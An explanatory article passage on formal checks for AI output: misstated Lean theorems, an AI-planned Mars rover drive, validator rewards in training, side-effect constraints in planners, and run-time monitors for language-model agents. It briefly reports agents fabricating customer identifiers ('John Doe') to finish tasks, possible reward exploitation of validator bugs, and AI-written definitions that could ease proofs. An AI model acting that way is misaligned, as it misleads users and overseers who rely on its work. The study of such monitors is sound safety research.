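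Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which is 0 at the negative even numbers, so the hypothesis excludes them. ζ has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the condition s ≠ 1 excludes it. Since other people wrote this statement more than a year before the proof, nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

Without the condition that excludes negative even numbers, the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis would be false, and no correct proof could exist. Adding a condition would be more dangerous. If the statement covered only numbers with a real part above 1, it would be true and easy to prove, because ζ is never 0 there. The kernel would accept a short proof, even though the statement would have almost nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis.

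Alpöge's release also proves a more general hypothesis about related functions, and the statements in that part were new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. Two of them require the real part to be strictly greater than 0, which excludes zeros that the hypothesis isn't about. Writing "at least 0" instead would have made those two statements false.

### Misstated theorems

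In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives an example of a theorem misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the type of natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false. It still compiles, because Lean checks only that the statement is meaningful. In this case, people would discover the mistake when nobody could prove the statement.

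The more common problem may be that a proof is valid but proves less than the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, many with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with such code and found that in about 38 (13%) the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that the check covered the main result.

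Some formal statements are also too long to read at a glance. One statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully.

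Buzzard argues that Axiom's proof of the theorem is the strongest evidence that those definitions are correct. This is reasonable, since a random mistake in the description of one group would probably make the classification false. But the argument doesn't cover mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove, and an AI system that writes both the definitions and the proof has more opportunity to make those.

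### Driving on Mars

Few practical tasks have a checker as strong as Lean's kernel. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Claude had planned. JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, describes the process in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a route as a series of waypoints. Signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer the rover directly, so engineers had to find mistakes before sending the commands.

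They ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to ensure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation, which the rover team uses every day, projected the rover's positions and checked for hazards along the way.

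JPL's engineers reviewed the plans too, and according to Anthropic they made only minor changes. One part of the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Photographs from the ground, which Claude had not received, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided that part into shorter segments. JPL describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", which fits the first draft better than the final version.

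The ripples matter because sand can end a mission. The rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. A simulation can test a route only against the terrain data it contains, however many variables it has. The drivers had better pictures of that corridor than the language model did. The team also checked only two routes, so a rare error in the simulation was unlikely to affect the result. If language models begin to generate many routes and the simulation picks the best, the simulation's errors will matter much more.

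### A plan validator as a training reward

A checker can also help to train a language model. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, did this with VAL, the plan validator from earlier sections, and a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their baseline model learned by imitating 40,000 problems with plans from a conventional planner, covering ten domains, or kinds of planning problem. Another version imitated those plans only briefly, in a more compact format, and then trained with these rewards:

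| VAL's result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid plan that reaches the goal | 1 |
| Plan that runs but misses the goal | 0.1 |
| Syntax error or other failure | 0 |
| Action whose preconditions don't hold | −0.1 |

For each problem, the language model wrote three plans, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. If the scores are 1, 0.1 and −0.1, the average is 0.33, so training favours only the successful plan. If all three plans fail in the same way, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. An untrained model almost always failed, so the researchers began with imitation.

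They then tested both versions on new problems from the ten familiar domains and from two unfamiliar ones. These are the percentages of valid plans:

| Test | Imitation only | Imitation, then VAL rewards |
|---|---|---|
| All ten familiar domains | 82.9 | 78.1 |
| Satellite (familiar) | 16 | 34 |
| Parking (familiar) | 56 | 14 |
| Both unfamiliar domains | 0 | 0 |

The comparison on familiar domains makes VAL's rewards look slightly less useful than they were. With the compact format, imitation alone reached only 72.2%, so the rewards made up for much of the format's disadvantage. They also reduced the need for a planner to supply solutions, though each pass through the training problems took about five times as long.

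On the unfamiliar domains, the plans usually had correct syntax and rarely broke a precondition, but they went in circles or wandered without reaching the goal. The model had probably learned patterns specific to the ten domains. The reward of 0.1 for a plan that runs but misses the goal is probably not the main cause, because the version trained only by imitation also produced such plans. Belcamino and colleagues tested only one small model and two new domains, and much larger models did better on new tasks in the tests described in the first section.

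As mentioned in the section on certificates, training may reward plans that exploit a bug in VAL. This risk grows with the number of plans VAL checks, and it judged about 96,000 in one pass, three for each of 32,000 training problems. A separate, formally verified validator would probably reject such plans in the final test, which would reveal them.

Even in familiar domains, more than one in five plans from the VAL-trained model were invalid. Anyone using such a model would still need to run a validator on each plan before carrying it out.

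## Limits on side effects, in planners and in agents

A plan validator checks that a plan works, but not what else the plan changes. The planner's search doesn't account for those changes either, because the goal describes only part of the final state and any state matching that part counts as success. If the goal is only that a package is in London, a plan that leaves the truck blocking the depot gate counts as much of a success as one that parks it.

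Planning researchers call such unrequested changes side effects, and have looked for ways to limit them since at least the 1990s. Developers of agents built on language models now have the same problem, and their agents often choose each action as they go.

### Forbidding a change, or undoing it

One of the examples that Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, use is a program told to reduce disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that had no backup. To prevent this, Weld and Etzioni add two kinds of condition to a planner:

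- dont-disturb(C): if C is true at the start, it must be true after every action.
- restore(C): if C is true at the start, it must be true at the end, unless the goal requires otherwise.

For the disk, the condition is dont-disturb("file f is on tape or on the disk"), for every file f. The planner may delete a file from the disk if there is a copy on tape, but it may not delete the only copy. Because the condition applies after every action, the planner also can't wipe the tape later if it holds the only remaining copy. Restore suits temporary changes, so a program that uncompresses old mail to search it should compress the mail again afterwards.

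Dont-disturb conditions override the goal, so if the only way to free space is to delete a file with no backup, the planner must refuse the order. The goal overrides restore conditions, because having to leave a file uncompressed is not a good enough reason to refuse.

Both conditions compare the world with its state at the start. For example, dont-disturb can forbid making any more private files readable by strangers, whereas a rule that no private file may ever be readable by strangers is impossible to satisfy if one already is. Doing nothing satisfies every dont-disturb condition, so users can add as many as they like without creating a contradiction.

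### How the planner repairs a violation

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of its effects with each condition. Suppose the planner is considering an action that would delete a thesis, and the thesis has no copy on tape. It has four possible responses:

| Response | When it is possible | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | the effect was already true at the start | the thesis was never on the disk |
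| Confront | the effect occurs only in some circumstances | the action empties a temporary folder, so the planner first moves the thesis out of it |
| Evade | the condition allows an alternative | the planner copies the thesis to tape first |
| Refuse | always | the planner drops the action and looks for another way to free space |

Each check takes little computation. The work grows with the number of effects multiplied by the number of terms in the conditions, so checking an action with 5 effects against conditions with 200 terms takes about 1,000 simple comparisons. It is harder to predict how the checks change the total search time. Refusing actions leaves fewer branches to explore, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe plan, and it may never stop.

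To satisfy restore conditions, the planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds actions to clean up. This is quick when most actions are easy to reverse, as in file systems and kitchens. It can fail if the planner has already chosen an action with permanent effects, even though a different action would have left nothing to clean up.

The method assumes that the planner is given the full starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action's description lists all its effects. The last assumption is especially hard to meet. If the description of the clean-up command doesn't mention that it empties a folder, a plan that deletes the thesis passes every check.

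### Preserving what others can do

Minimizing change of any kind can work badly, though it avoids the tedium of listing every fact worth protecting. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) includes a test problem in which a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals can't cross the oil, and the truck can clean only three squares. The shortest route stops a beaver from reaching a tree or a pile of wood, and a raccoon from reaching a fountain. Minimizing change reduces the number of altered facts from 17 to 13, but the animals still can't reach any of the three places.

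Klassen and colleagues give the planner a list of goals that others might have, each with a weight. A plan's score is the total weight of the goals it makes impossible to achieve. If each weight is the probability that someone will pursue that goal next, the plan with the lowest score is the least likely to make the next person's goal impossible.

An ordinary cost-minimizing planner can do this if the problem is changed. Once the truck has reached the factory, the planner must go through the list of goals and, for each one, either find a plan by which the animal could still reach it or add the goal's weight to the cost. In the truck problem, the best plan cleans squares that the animals need and blocks only one goal. A stricter version protects the routes that others intend to use, so that they don't have to find new ones.

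These are the combined results for ten small test problems:

| Method | Others' plans blocked, out of 52 | Others' goals put out of reach, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | 40 | 6 |
| Fewest changes | 33 | 4 |
| Protect others' plans | 11 | not reported |
| Protect others' goals | not reported | 1 |

In one problem, minimizing change made a goal unreachable that could still be reached after the ordinary plan. Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem, while the methods for limiting side effects took between 5 and 97 seconds, plus up to 18 seconds to convert the problem. Tripling the number of objects in one problem, with nothing else changed, raised the conversion time from about one second to 50.

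The researchers chose problems in which agents could easily obstruct each other, so the benefit may be smaller on other problems. A plan that protects every listed goal can still block an unlisted one. The method accounts only for what others can do after the plan ends, although people and robots usually act at the same time.

A planner also can't protect a vase if its domain model can't represent whether the vase is broken, and people who write a model for one task usually leave such facts out. Models learned from data may describe many more effects, and *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may then become an important problem for planners.

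*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes a similar method for agents that learn by trial and error, which gives them an extra reward for remaining able to carry out future tasks. Klassen and colleagues explain why it matters whose tasks count. A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still reach the tool itself, but has put it out of a shorter robot's reach.

### Constraints over whole plans

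A PDDL goal originally described only the final state. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended the language so that a user can also restrict the states along the way:

| Constraint | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always p | p is true in every state, including the first | the vaccine stays cold |
| at-most-once p | p is true during at most one stretch of the plan | the truck stops in Lille no more than once |
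| sometime-before p q | if p is ever true, q was true earlier | an inspector has seen the package before it leaves customs |
| sometime-after p q | if p is ever true, q is true then or later | if the truck's door is open, someone closes it |
| within t p | p is true by step t | the package arrives by step 10 |

A user can put such constraints in a single problem or in the domain model. The domain model is the natural place for safety conditions and legal requirements, because everyone who uses the model then inherits them.

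Constraints can also be soft, which means that the planner may break them but incurs a penalty. The total penalty depends on how the user writes the constraint, which is easy to get wrong. If the user writes one preference that all 1,000 files survive, the planner incurs the penalty when it loses the first file, and losing the other 999 adds nothing. If the user writes a separate preference for each file, every loss adds a penalty.

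A planner can enforce a ban simply by discarding any state that breaks it. But some permitted states lead unavoidably to a forbidden one, such as a truck being on a one-way road to a closed bridge. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) presents ways for a planner to learn from its own search which states are traps like this. In a large experiment, these techniques often did better than only discarding forbidden states. A planner that enters a trap wastes only computing time, because it can go back and try another branch, but an agent acting in the world usually can't go back.

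### Monitors and fallback controllers

A monitor, sometimes called a shield, checks each action just before an agent carries it out. In a physical system, engineers often pair the monitor with a simple, trusted controller that takes over whenever the main controller proposes something unsafe. The main controller can then be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, because the safety guarantee depends only on the monitor and the simple controller.

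Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 4 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 4 metres to stop. A monitor checks it every half second, during which the robot travels 2 metres. If the wall is 3 metres away, the robot won't hit it before the next check, so a monitor that checks only for a collision in that interval lets it continue, even though it can no longer stop in time. A sound monitor lets the robot continue only if it could still stop from where it will be at the next check, which requires 2 + 4 = 6 metres, and otherwise applies the brakes at once.

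The general argument uses the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. The system is always safe if it starts in that set, the monitor permits only actions certain to keep it there, and the fallback also keeps it there. The ACAS X proofs used the same idea, allowing advice only if later advice could still prevent a near collision.

This guarantee holds under several conditions:

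- Every action passes through the monitor.
- The monitor's information is accurate, or its margins allow for the errors.
- The model covers everything that can happen between checks, such as a wet floor that doubles the braking distance.
- The fallback works from every state in the set and takes over in time.

A software agent's usual fallback is to stop, which isn't always safe. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight to book a different one, and the monitor then blocks the new booking because it breaks a fare rule. Both decisions follow the airline's policy, but the customer has no flight. To prevent this, the monitor would have to block the cancellation until it was clear the new booking would be allowed.

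### Rules for agents that use tools

Researchers began adding such checks to agents soon after language models became able to control tools. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) describes a module for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The module's safety constraints are written in a formal language. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to make a payment and the amount exceeds a limit, the system asks the user to confirm the payment.

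Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and call run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce limits on agents. They report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by agents that execute code. Agent-C steers the language model toward a permitted tool call while it is writing the call, so less needs to be blocked. With it, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. ProbGuard uses records of earlier runs to estimate when a violation is likely. It reduced household agents' unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of tasks.

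Most of these results come from a single study in one or two settings. Dantas and colleagues give the lowest possible rating to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims. A repeat of their search found ten relevant studies they had missed.

Some checks can run before the agent starts. The tool AgentProof checked 18 agent workflows and found that more than half violated a rule about human approval. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) tests whether language models account for physical safety when they translate household commands into PDDL, and runs a planner on the result. A working plan is only limited evidence of safety, because an error in the PDDL, such as a missing safety precondition, can make a plan easier to find.

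### Does blocking cost completed tasks?

The most striking claim in the survey is that blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks completed safely in most settings. It comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, who tested two small language models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A second copy of the same model, with the company's rules in its instructions, accepted or rejected each action. These are percentages of all tasks:

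| Language model and setting | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Dantas and colleagues attribute the result to blocked agents finding other unsafe routes. But agents without a verifier also completed almost no tasks safely, so blocking can't be the main cause. Blocking had little effect on the total number of completed tasks, but it measurably increased computing, because agents with a verifier processed between 2 and 2.8 times as much text.

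Most of the violations came from made-up identifiers, which GPT-OSS-20B used in 94% of its runs in the shop. In one run, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent tried "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task. The verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but that figure probably leaves out most of the made-up identifiers, because including them would imply far more rejections than the study recorded.

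Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary code to check that every identifier has already appeared in the agent's records. They did not test this, but it should stop this kind of violation without relying on a second language model's judgment.

### Checking the plan as well as each action

A monitor that can only block actions can enforce PDDL's sometime-before constraints, such as "check whether the customer has flown before cancelling". It can't enforce sometime-after constraints, such as "after writing a file, read it back to confirm the contents", because no single action breaks them and the agent violates them by stopping too early.

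He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, describe a system that handles both. People first turn a company's policy into formulas, with help from a language model. For each task, the language model writes a plan with branches, such as "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancel it, otherwise decline". Before the agent uses any tool, a program verifier called Dafny tries to prove three things:

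- Every tool call has valid inputs.
- The plan can't get stuck.
- Every path through the plan follows the policy.

If the proof fails, the language model can revise the plan up to eight times. A monitor then checks every call during the task. When it blocks one, the plan shows the agent what to do instead.

He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four language models. These are the numbers of completed tasks for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6:

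| Test | Tasks | Completed, no checks | Completed without a violation, no checks | Completed with Soteria, all without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 32 | 26 | 44 |
| Shop | 114 | 61 | 53 | 103 |
| Toolathlon (terminal, files and documents) | 43 | 13 | 5 | 8 |

In the airline and shop tests, all four language models completed more tasks with Soteria than without any checks, so limits don't have to make an agent less useful. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed five fewer tasks with Soteria than without checks, but it completed three more without a violation. Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed fewer tasks, GPT-5.4-mini completed the same number, and Gemini 3 Flash completed slightly more.

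None of the four language models committed a violation with Soteria, but the monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations, so a perfect score shows mainly that the monitor works. The researchers also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while reviewing the results. An independent test would have someone else read the policy and look for violations that the formulas don't cover.

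The monitor was essential. In a test on the airline tasks, verifying the plans without it reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash, partly because the language model doesn't always follow its own plan. Adding reusable plans for standard procedures left the totals at 12 and 22, and then adding the monitor reduced both to zero.

### Guaranteed safe AI

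*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, would extend this approach to much more capable systems. As the first section explained, its guarantees hold relative to a world model and a safety specification. The case for it is that testing can't cover everything a highly capable system might do in new situations, whereas a proof covers every situation in the model. The model can allow for a range of possibilities, as robust optimization does, so it doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen.

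A simple bound shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose the proof limits the chance of harm to ε if the model is right, and δ is the chance that events fall outside the model. Then:

chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the total is about one in a hundred, so a better proof would barely reduce it.

Critics object that nobody has an adequate world model for open-ended settings, so δ there is large or unknown. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes incomplete models as inevitable in such settings because precise modelling has practical limits. Allowing for more possibilities makes δ smaller, but it also makes more actions look dangerous. For example, a model in which any email might cause serious harm would stop an assistant from sending email.

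Harm is also hard to specify. Weld and Etzioni doubted that conditions like theirs were the right way to represent it, and their conditions concern definite facts, such as whether a file exists. A general assistant can do harm by revealing a confidence or giving bad medical advice, and nobody has a formula that covers such cases. *LLM Agentic System Safety Requires Hybrid Alignment* suggests training language models to consult records of what a user has gathered over many sessions, but adds that experts in each field would have to specify how.

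Supporters reply that narrow domains are enough to start with. This is a good answer for systems like ACAS X, where a few quantities describe the danger, and for customer service, where an agent can act only through a short list of tools. For the airline, He and colleagues needed just 24 formulas, and for the shop 33; each set took a few hours to write. The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars have also covered the subject, in *Using PDDL Planning to Ensure Safety in LLM-based Agents* (2026).

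But the reply does not cover the general-purpose systems that were a large part of the reason for the proposal. A narrow domain can also widen while the rules stay the same. An airline agent with only booking tools can affect little beyond reservations. If its developers later add a command line, it can delete files or send customer data elsewhere, and the 24 formulas cover neither action.
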